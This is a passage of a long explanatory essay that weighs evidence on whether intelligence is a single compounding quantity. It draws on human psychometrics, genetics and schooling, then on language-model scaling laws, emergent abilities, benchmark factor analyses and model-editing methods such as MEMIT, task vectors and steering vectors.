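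Unlike Thomson's bonds, these processes don't just add up. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that strength in one general process can't offset weakness in another, though specific skills within one field can make up for each other. Suppose a person's verbal skill is enough for 90% of verbal problems and their spatial skill is enough for 60% of spatial ones, but they solve a problem only if their attention holds. If it holds half the time, they solve 45% of the verbal problems and 30% of the spatial ones. If it always holds, they solve 90% and 60%. Better attention raises both scores, but it also widens the gap between them from 15 to 30 percentage points.

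This fits two findings that a simple general cause doesn't explain. Correlations between tests are weaker among people with high overall ability, and a person's worst performances on a task predict *g* better than their best ones do. Kovacs and Conway conclude that *g* mostly reflects what makes people fail. *Getting Spearman off the skyhook*, a reply to their theory, questions whether processes inferred from mental tests correspond to anything the brain does, and so whether they can explain much. It also suggests that *g* may be a composite at the biological level but a real trait at the psychological one.

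### Evidence that can separate the explanations

Scores from a single occasion often can't distinguish between these theories. Van der Maas and colleagues note that a mutualism model with equal weights and a one-factor model with equal loadings predict exactly the same relations between scores. Following people over time gives more information, because mutualism predicts that people who start with better vocabulary will gain more in reasoning, and that people who start with better reasoning will gain more in vocabulary.

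*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) compared a *g* model, a mutualism model and investment theory, in which reasoning helps people acquire knowledge but not the other way round. The study tested the vocabulary and reasoning of 785 people aged 14 to 25, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. Higher scores on either test predicted larger gains on the other, which fits the mutualism model. The misfit statistic, where lower is better, was 30.1 for the *g* model, 26.3 for investment theory and 0.13 for mutualism. Even after a penalty for its extra complexity, the mutualism model was about 20 million times more likely than either of the others to be the best model.

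That figure is less decisive than it sounds, because it compares only three models and the study used only two tests. The study also didn't intervene to improve anyone's vocabulary, so something else, such as a good school, might have raised vocabulary first and reasoning later. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, replicated the result in 227 children aged 6 to 8 and added a third round of testing. But *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, a comment based on simulated reanalyses, challenges a similar claim about 160 Chinese schoolchildren.

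The psychologist Gilles Gignac has argued against mutualism. If abilities become correlated by helping each other, he says, the general factor should get stronger through childhood, but it seems to be stable from about the age of three. The model's proponents reply that his main premise is wrong.

Genetic data are evidence against the simplest single-cause explanation of intelligence. *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* reports an analysis of 12 cognitive traits in UK Biobank, a large British health study. A single genetic factor fitted the data badly, scoring 0.71 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.95, while three correlated factors scored 0.96. This doesn't rule out a general cause, because one could explain the correlations between the three factors.

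*Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, which compares Austrians tested between 2005 and 2018, reports that scores rose while the positive correlations between tests weakened. A rise in one general ability would not obviously weaken these correlations, so the finding suggests that a population can get better at the tests through more specific abilities.

The theories can also be true together. A 2017 paper by van der Maas and colleagues combines mutual help, overlapping tests and a few especially influential processes, such as working memory. This combined model seems more plausible than any one of the theories alone, but its many mechanisms make it harder to refute.

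### Thousands of genetic variants and the choice of embryos

Genes and environment both contribute substantially to differences in intelligence, and an article in The Psychologist notes that heritability, the share of the differences associated with genes, is higher in adulthood than in childhood. To find the genes, researchers compare the DNA of huge numbers of people at places where it commonly varies. *Gene discovery and polygenic prediction from a genome-wide association study of educational attainment* (Lee et al., 2018) studied 1.1 million people and found 1,271 variants associated with time spent in education. The median variant was associated with 1.7 extra weeks of schooling. By 2022, a study of 3 million people had raised the count to 3,952.

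A polygenic score adds up such tiny effects across a person's genome. The best score from Lee and colleagues accounted for 7 to 10% of the variation in cognitive test performance. Researchers use education partly because it is easy to record. *Multivariate genome-wide analysis reveals shared genetic architecture and brain structural correlates* combines six datasets, including one on education that covers 848,919 people and one on intelligence that covers 110,988. But the scores also pick up the effects of family background. In the 2022 study, the association between the score and education was little more than half as strong when the researchers isolated the effect of a person's own genes.

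Parents who use IVF could, in principle, choose the embryo with the highest score. Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated that with the scores of that time, the top embryo would average about 2.5 IQ points more than its siblings. The result for any one child would be very uncertain. In large families with grown children, they found that the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of families.

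More embryos and better scores would help, but with diminishing returns. Suppose a score accounts for 10% of the variation in IQ. About half of that variation occurs among one couple's embryos, so the predicted part of their IQ has a standard deviation of 15 × √0.05, or 3.4 points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 5.2 points. The best of a hundred is 2.51 above, a gain of 8.4. Ten times as many embryos therefore increase the gain by only about 60%. Both gains would be smaller if the score predicted differences between siblings less accurately than differences between strangers.

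Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated that with much better genetic knowledge, selecting the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by 11.5 points, and selecting the best of a thousand would raise it by 24.3. Selecting the best of ten in each of five generations might add as much as 65 points, though they expected less because the returns would diminish. These figures are calculations rather than measurements of children, but the logic is the same as in animal breeding. Selection can change a trait greatly by shifting thousands of variants at once, even though changing any one of them would do almost nothing.

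### Schooling and practice

The best evidence for an environmental effect comes from education. People who stay in school longer have higher IQs, but this could be because intelligent people stay longer. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled 142 estimates from studies that try to rule this out, covering 42 datasets and more than 600,000 people. They found that an extra year of education raises IQ by roughly 1 to 5 points.

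The estimated gain in test scores from an extra year of schooling depends on the method. Studies that adjust for people's earlier test scores give an average of about 1.2 points a year, but they can miss influences, such as motivation, that affect both schooling and later scores. Studies of laws that forced pupils to stay longer give about 2.1. They avoid most of that problem, but mainly measure the effect on pupils who would otherwise have left. Studies that compare children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school give about 5.2. Those children were usually still at school when tested, so some of the gain may fade. The pooled results nevertheless show benefits lasting into old age.

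It is less clear whether schooling raises general ability. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) used data on Scots who took an intelligence test at 11 and a range of tests at about 70. After adjustment for the childhood score, the model that best fitted the data had education improving certain skills directly rather than through *g*. Schooling would then be a set of improvements to separate skills, which is still valuable because people use those skills.

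Practising one mental task produces much narrower gains. Owen and colleagues (2010), in *Putting brain training to the test*, had 11,430 people train online for six weeks. Participants improved at every task they practised, but the researchers found no transfer to other tasks, even closely related ones. The training was light, and more demanding programmes have appeared to work better. Au and colleagues (2015) pooled 20 studies of a difficult memory exercise and found an average gain in reasoning of 0.24 standard deviations, or between three and four IQ points. But Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) reviewed 87 publications on training working memory and found no convincing improvement in intelligence when the comparison group was also given an activity. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from motivation or expecting to improve.

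Weak transfer fits poorly with the view that the brain has one general capacity that exercise can strengthen. It fits better with mutualism, in which weak links between abilities are enough to produce a strong general factor. But it isn't good evidence for mutualism, because training may improve a person's technique on a task without changing the underlying ability.

### Why these gains don't measure compounding

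Human intelligence therefore has many small causes, and both selection and schooling can still raise it. The lack of a single location for intelligence in AI isn't enough to show that AI can't be improved, because children's intelligence has no single location either and schooling raises it. But Good's intelligence explosion depends on more intelligent designers making larger improvements, and these studies don't measure what their subjects go on to design. An extra year of school may add three IQ points, but the pupil doesn't then improve schooling. In embryo selection, geneticists choose the embryos, and a second round works the same way whether or not the first made anyone more intelligent.

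The economist William Dickens has described a loop that is the closest thing to compounding in this research. In his example, a child who is slightly better at basketball gets better coaching, which improves their play further and attracts still better coaching. Something similar might happen with intellectual skills, which could help explain why IQ scores rose over the 20th century. But as in the mutualism model, such a loop may only multiply an initial advantage by some fixed amount and then level off.

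A direct test would require making a group of researchers more intelligent, measuring how much faster they found ways of raising intelligence, and then repeating the process with the people who benefited. With embryo selection, each round would take more than 20 years.

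## Evidence from benchmarks: whether model capability is one quantity and whether it appears suddenly

Developers can train a series of AI models that differ only in size, or in how much data and compute went into them, and give them all the same tests. Researchers can't vary human brains in this way. The test results are evidence about whether capability responds predictably to inputs that developers control, and whether a model has one capability or many.

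### Scaling laws

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program adjusts the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The loss, a measure of the model's error, is the average over many tokens of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08, and raising that probability to 1/4 would lower the loss to about 1.39.

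Scaling laws relate this loss to a model's size, its training data and its compute. Researchers train many models in otherwise similar ways, plot each one's final loss against one of these inputs on logarithmic axes, and look for a curve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) traces the classical results to papers by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. The usual curve is a power law, which for compute *C* has the form

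*L* = *E* + *A*/*C*ᵅ

Here *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable, and researchers fit the constants *A* and *α* to the data. If *α* is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the part of the loss above *E* by about 11%, and halving that part takes about a million times as much compute.

This smooth curve is good evidence against the claim that nobody can scale up an emergent capability. A model's skill at predicting text is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, yet a developer can fit the curve to small models and use it to estimate, before training a much larger one, how well that model will predict text. In this respect, skill at prediction is more like temperature than market efficiency.

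But each equal improvement on the curve requires many times more compute than the one before, so the curve doesn't support increasing returns. If progress is to accelerate by itself, the cause has to be something the curve doesn't include, such as models that help researchers find training methods that need less compute.

People use models to answer questions and write programs, and success at such tasks follows the inputs to training less closely than loss does. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Lourie and colleagues that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. On other tasks, scores may stay flat and then rise sharply, fall as models grow, or fall and later recover.

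Benchmark accuracy can be predictable even when its curve is irregular. In 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion weights, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that the logarithm of accuracy on twelve popular benchmarks followed a power law, as long as the ratio of training data to model size stayed the same. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to extend each task's past results, rather than looking for one formula that fits every task. The network's average error in predicting accuracy on 66 tasks was 2.0%, compared with 3.6% for a standard S-shaped curve.

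### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if small models lack it, large models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. This definition doesn't mention parts and wholes. By this standard the temperature of a gas isn't emergent, because it is predictable.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats a well-known example of an ability that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. On a test of three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and some specialised coding tasks among the other examples.

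Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Consider a task with ten steps, all of which have to be right, and suppose that a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰. If each new model in a series raises *p* by ten percentage points, the results look like this:

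| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 100% | 10 | 100% |

If we count correct steps, progress follows a straight line, but if we count only completed tasks, the results stay near zero for the first three models and then leap. Taking logarithms also removes most of the apparent suddenness, because the logarithm of *p*¹⁰ is ten times the logarithm of *p*. This may partly explain why the logarithm of accuracy has followed such a simple law.

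A pass mark has a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a benchmark that reports only whether a hidden score is above some threshold. The score rises steadily with the logarithm of the model's size, but the reported result goes from 0 to 1 at a single point.

The addition results fit this explanation fairly well. Suppose every answer has three digits and a model gets each digit right independently. To get 1%, 8% and 80% of whole answers right, the three models would need to get about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. From 6 to 13 billion weights is a little over one doubling, and from 13 to 175 billion is almost four. Accuracy on single digits would therefore rise by about 19 percentage points per doubling at first and by about 13 later, so improvement would slow down. Real addition involves carrying, so the digits aren't independent, but the example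 shows that scores on whole answers can rise sharply with little or no acceleration in accuracy on single digits.

A jump that comes from the scoring can still matter a great deal in practice. A person who needs all ten steps done has little use for a model that gets 60% of steps right. The effect is stronger for longer tasks. On a task with a hundred steps, a model that is 99% reliable at each step finishes 37% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable finishes 90% of the time. AI research involves long chains of steps, so a gradual gain in reliability could make models useful for it fairly suddenly. This would be a threshold rather than compounding, because the success rate on a task of any given length can't go above 100%.

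### Loss as a guide to ability

Later researchers tried to avoid the irregular curves by plotting success on a task against a model's loss instead of its size or compute. They could then predict loss from compute, and success on the task from loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities when their loss is the same, even if they differ in size and design. A small model that trains for longer can therefore reach an ability that first appeared in a larger one.

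The condition about training data matters because a developer who adds more mathematics to the data may change what a model can do at any given loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* notes that further training after pretraining, for example on following instructions, can also shift scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute. So loss is a good guide to ability among models trained with the same training recipe but a poorer guide across recipes, and an AI system would have to find better recipes to improve its successors.

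### Jumps that remain under smooth measures

Scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of small language models whose developers saved copies at many points during training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and ten versions of each size, which started from different random weights. In one task, the input was the digits 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, and the model had to predict the next digit, 9.

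Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, but all ten versions at each of the two largest sizes did. The point in training at which a version learned it varied at random, though larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability that the model gave to the right answer, which is a continuous measure, stayed very low for much of training and then jumped between one saved copy and the next.

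Baherwani and colleagues traced the leap to attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on when it predicts the next one. Around the time of the leap, heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to concentrate on particular tokens. When the researchers took the copy of the model saved just before the leap and gave 16 of its heads the attention patterns they had just after it, the earlier copy could do most of what the later one could. No single head was enough, because the repetition task needed one kind of head to attend to the previous token and another to copy from the earlier sequence. A model with only one kind could make little progress.

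The same team saw this more precisely in an artificial task where each of 16 output bits depends on 3 of 16 input bits. The loss stayed flat for long stretches between sharp drops, and each drop came when the model learned which three inputs determined one of the outputs. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the right inputs from the start, the model learned the task smoothly and almost immediately.

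These results are compatible with smooth scaling laws. If a model acquires thousands of small skills at different times, its average loss can fall smoothly even though it learns each skill abruptly. The experiments covered only small models and simple tasks, so they don't show that a large model learns to design experiments in the same way. But they give little support to the idea that one sudden jump will take AI far beyond human intelligence. The jumps that researchers have traced to a mechanism are in narrow skills, and larger models acquired those skills earlier and more reliably.

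### A stricter meaning of emergence

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell think that most of this debate isn't about emergence. A sudden rise in a score may surprise an observer, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the system has reorganised itself. A computer program that works only once its last line is in place also improves abruptly, but this isn't usually called emergence.

What they require is a compressed description that still predicts what the system will do. We could in principle describe a fluid by the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics predicts its flow from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, and ignores the molecules. On their account, a model has an emergent capability only if a small number of higher-level variables inside it explain its behaviour without reference to individual weights. They look for some of five signs:

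- The system takes on a new organisation, with a simpler description, as it grows.
- It changes organisation abruptly, as matter does in a phase transition.
- It forms compressed internal representations and uses them.
- It develops an internal "alphabet" of basic elements from which it builds up the rest.
- It can use what it learned on one task to do different ones.

The main test case for Krakauer and colleagues is OthelloGPT, a model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. This is the right kind of evidence, because the next legal moves can be worked out from the state of the board, which takes much less information to describe than the whole history of the game. But another study described the same internal model as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues found only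 weak evidence that the model's predictions depended on its representation of the board. They conclude that the case is unproven.

The Pythia experiment supplies some of what was missing there. Baherwani and colleagues transplanted attention patterns and showed that the mechanism causes the ability. The mechanism for the repetition task can be described in one sentence, but this still describes only one small skill. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

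This criterion is nearly the opposite of Bedau's criterion for weak emergence. Bedau calls a property emergent if nobody can derive it from the parts without running the system, whereas Krakauer and colleagues call it emergent only if there is a shorter way to describe and predict the whole. A system can meet both criteria, because the short description may be one that nobody could have derived from the parts. Krakauer and colleagues say that higher-level descriptions provide "levers for control and design", so a capability that is emergent in their sense should be easier to adjust. Their definition therefore doesn't support the argument that intelligence, being emergent, can't be improved.

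They also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they see as doing more with less. A gifted mathematician explains many things with a few ideas, while a calculator has many engineered functions and can't build analogies between them. They suspect that language models are closer to the calculator. If they are right, models may do research inefficiently, which would matter where compute is scarce, but inefficient research can still produce discoveries.

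### How the Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale

Developers retire benchmarks quickly. Every model of a few years ago would have scored zero on a test that is hard enough for today's best models, and the tests of that time are now too easy. To compare older and newer models, the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Examiners use a similar method to compare students who sat different exams. If some models have taken both an old test and a new one, Epoch can use their results to work out how much harder the new one is, and then compare models that have no test in common.

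Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of a model on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply it separates models of similar ability. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with a capability of 150 should score 59% and 72%.

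A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores, without using release dates or training compute. The first published version, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current version also estimates how uncertain each value is, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41, and *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, July 2026) reported that seven newly added ones feed into the index.

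The scale has no natural zero or unit. The formula would predict the same scores if we added 100 to every capability and difficulty, or if we doubled them all and halved every slope. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but because the zero is arbitrary, it would be meaningless to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

Equal steps on the index multiply the ratio of right to wrong answers by a constant, much as in a chess rating. Ten points multiply that ratio by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by about 2.2 on WeirdML. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index was launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The same progress can therefore be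 a straight line on the index and exponential growth in task length, so neither shape is evidence for or against an intelligence explosion.

The index assumes that one number can represent a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say that this assumption is false and that they made it for simplicity. The formula still accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in results on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. The prediction errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do better than predicted on GeoBench.

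A single number works less well for comparing people with models, because it can't place a person both above and below the same model. Most people find the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI easy but do little better than chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while many models have done well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI.

### What factor analyses of benchmark scores find

Researchers can also look for a general factor in models' scores without assuming one, as psychologists do with people's scores. They often use principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, the second accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

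Models' rankings on different benchmarks correlate strongly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used larger samples. Zhu counted a model run at different levels of effort as separate configurations. An earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, the critic of mutualism, had an even larger sample.

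| Analysis | Models or configurations | Benchmarks | Share of variation on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |

All these shares are higher than the 40 to 60% that Krakauer gives as typical of people. One reason is that the AI models tested vary widely in overall ability, since newer models generally had more compute and better methods. People's scores would also correlate very strongly if psychologists gave the same tests to a group aged from 5 to 25, because the older members would be better at almost everything.

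Researchers can correct for this by estimating how scores rise with release date and analysing only how far each model falls above or below the trend. In Krakauer's data, this reduces the first component's share of the variation from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's analysis, which counts only the variation that benchmarks have in common, the first factor's share drops from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu's estimate is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no drop. A strong general factor remains in both studies, so the passage of time isn't the whole explanation. The correction may remove too much, because some of the trend is real progress in general capability.

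The number of further factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. Zhu kept a factor only if it was larger than random numbers would usually produce. Twelve benchmarks give 12 units of variation to explain, and the first factor accounted for 9.53 of them, far above the limit of 1.79 for random data. The second accounted for less than one unit and failed the test. Burnell and colleagues, in a study of 29 models described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size.

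The second component differs between studies. In Krakauer's, it explained about 7% of the variation and separated simple arithmetic problems and short programming tasks from competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the data behind the ECI, where the first component explained about half the variation and the second was only borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on the second component were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness".

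Krakauer suggests that the general factor has been weakening as developers turn to models that reason at length before they answer, but the sample includes only four recent models. The first component explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among the four models released after September 2024. Four models with completely unrelated scores would give a figure of about 64% by chance. When Krakauer added the newer models to the older ones, the share stayed above 90%. Zhu's much larger sample, from July 2026, still has one dominant factor.

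A smaller factor can be useful even if it fails a statistical test. Zhu predicted scores on each of four benchmarks that imitate paid work from scores on the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors did better than the average with the prediction methods that worked best, but worse with another family of methods. One number therefore summarizes most of what the benchmarks measure about a model, and the rest is small but probably not just noise.

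### Why models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others

These correlations have at least two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, and developers must work on each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that do many things and developers can afford to work on all of them. The benchmark scores would look much the same in either case.

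The history of AI contains examples of both. AlphaGo was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. But early language models, trained only to predict ordinary web text, beat specialised systems at many language tasks. The Claudiness component is weak evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on coding and long tasks, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also pay heavily for specialised training data, which they would have less reason to do if one improvement raised every score.

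The choice of models also exaggerates the general factor. Most models in these samples are products that companies designed to be good at everything. A sample that included many systems like AlphaGo would show weaker correlations. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the related point that IQ tests at best correlate with a wider set of abilities in one species. Likewise, the correlations between benchmarks describe models that companies build in roughly similar ways for similar customers, and may not hold for a model that an AI system has optimised for a narrower purpose.

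The difference matters for self-improvement. If the deep explanation is right, training models to write better code should also make them better at choosing experiments, but if it is the contingent one, their judgement about experiments may lag and become a bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had recently sped up on measures dominated by programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. It did not find this on WeirdML, where models have five attempts to write working code and no outside tools.

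## Evidence from interventions: whether capability can be edited inside a model

Researchers can change one part of a model and test what else changes. These experiments can help show whether the model's abilities share a cause, which correlations between benchmark scores don't show. They also directly test the claim that intelligence is spread across a whole system and so can't be edited. The results depend heavily on what the researcher is trying to edit.

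### Rewriting a stored fact

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, a layer takes in a long list of numbers, called activations, adjusts it and passes it on. Much of the adjusting consists of multiplying the list by large tables of weights, called matrices. Suppose a researcher wants a model to answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. ROME and MEMIT, two widely used editing methods, work roughly like this:

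1. Record the list of numbers, *k*, that reaches a chosen matrix *W* when the model reads "Eiffel Tower". The matrix turns *k* into an output, *Wk*, which leads later layers to "Paris".
2. Search for a different output, *v*, that would lead the later layers to "Rome".
3. Change *W* just enough that *k* produces *v*.

In its simplest form, the third step replaces *W* with

*W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

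This gives exactly the right output for *k*, but it also shifts the output for any other input *q* by (*v* − *Wk*) times the overlap *k*ᵀ*q*/*k*ᵀ*k*, which is zero only if the two inputs are orthogonal. If the overlap is 2%, one edit causes an error of only 2% of the size of a full edit, but 1,000 edits that push in unrelated directions cause an error of about √1,000 × 2%, or 63%.

Real models break down this way. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), which tests edits to medical facts, LLaMA models edited with MEMIT scored zero on both general knowledge and school mathematics, and some of their output was random punctuation. A newer method, AlphaEdit, preserved most of the models' abilities after 100 edits. It changes a matrix only in ways that keep the matrix's output the same for a chosen set of other inputs. *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025)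 describes AlphaEdit as nearly lossless.

The usual tests can miss the damage that editing does to a model. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability*, made 1,000 edits in a row with each of five combinations of model and method. Three of the five ended up no better than guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, even though the edits still registered as completely successful. In a milder case, the MMLU score didn't change, but the model got worse in another way. Anand measured how strongly it favored its own learned answer over one in a document it was given. On facts that nobody had edited, this preference varied 36% less from case to case than before, so the model distinguished less between documents it should and shouldn't rely on.

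Newer methods keep working over more edits, though most of the evidence comes from their inventors. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that its method, MOSE, preserves general abilities over 500 edits to short facts. In *ManiEdit* (2026), which tests edits to longer free text on a different model, MOSE's scores fall to near zero by 500 edits, and ManiEdit is the only method whose scores do not collapse. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that 10,000 edits with its own method barely change most test scores.

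Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, propose an explanation for the collapse. Each weight matrix amplifies some patterns in its input far more than others. They found that general ability is closely tied to these dominant patterns and that repeated edits gradually disrupt them. When they protected the patterns, models kept much more of their ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits. This is some evidence that general ability depends on structure that many skills share. But it only shows that a local change can destroy general ability, which is much easier than improving it.

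### Adding and merging skills

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a narrower set of examples. The list of changes this makes to the model's weights is called a task vector. According to *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), adding several task vectors to the original model produces one model that is good at all the tasks, and sometimes better at them than the separately fine-tuned models. Subtracting a task vector can remove a skill or an unwanted behaviour.

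Suppose one of the original weights is 0.50. Fine-tuning on legal documents raises it to 0.56, and fine-tuning on medical documents lowers it to 0.47. The task vectors contain +0.06 and −0.03 for this weight, so adding both gives 0.53, which is too low for law and too high for medicine. Merging the two fine-tuned models by averaging their weights is the same as adding half of each task vector, and both give 0.515 here.

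It is surprising that this works in a network with billions of interacting weights. One partial explanation, from *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024), is that the combined model's internal features are approximately the sum of the separate models' features. The skills still interfere with each other. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) says that current methods don't reach the ideal, in which a merged model performs as well on each task as a model tuned for that task alone. Removing a skill also has side effects, and the standard test allows some of them. In *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025), for example, the model has to keep only 95% of its performance on a control task after a subtraction.

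Combining skills with task vectors takes little compute, but someone must first train a model on each skill. Task vectors are therefore of limited use for giving an AI system an ability that no existing model has.

### Steering a model's activations

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a program adds to a layer's activations as the model runs, leaving the weights unchanged. Researchers used to calculate steering vectors from the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting kinds of text, such as cheerful and gloomy sentences. More recently, they have trained the vectors by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Developers also use RL to turn a pretrained "base" model into a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. In that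 case, RL adjusts all of the model's weights.

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, compared using RL to train only steering vectors with using it to train all of a model's weights. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, they trained one vector per layer, about 131,000 numbers in total. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 66% to 87%, the same as with full training. On the harder MATH problems, it rose from 33% to 51%, compared with 52% for full training. In the other three models, the vectors usually fell a few points short of full training, though a small Qwen model scored 51% on MATH with them and 44% with full training. In every case, the vectors produced about 80% or more of the gain from full training.

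Some of that gain has little to do with reasoning. In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector for the last layer of a Qwen mathematics model and closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training. The vector's main effect was to make solutions more likely to begin with the word "To". When the researchers added "To" to the end of each question, without any vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain, which is hard to count as an increase in intelligence. The vectors also don't always work in other models. A set trained on the mathematics model made a closely related general-purpose model worse at mathematics.

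Whether a steering vector works can depend on how the rest of the network processes it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found a direction in a base model's activations that makes the corresponding reasoning model backtrack, or abandon one line of working and try another. The same direction did not make the base model backtrack.

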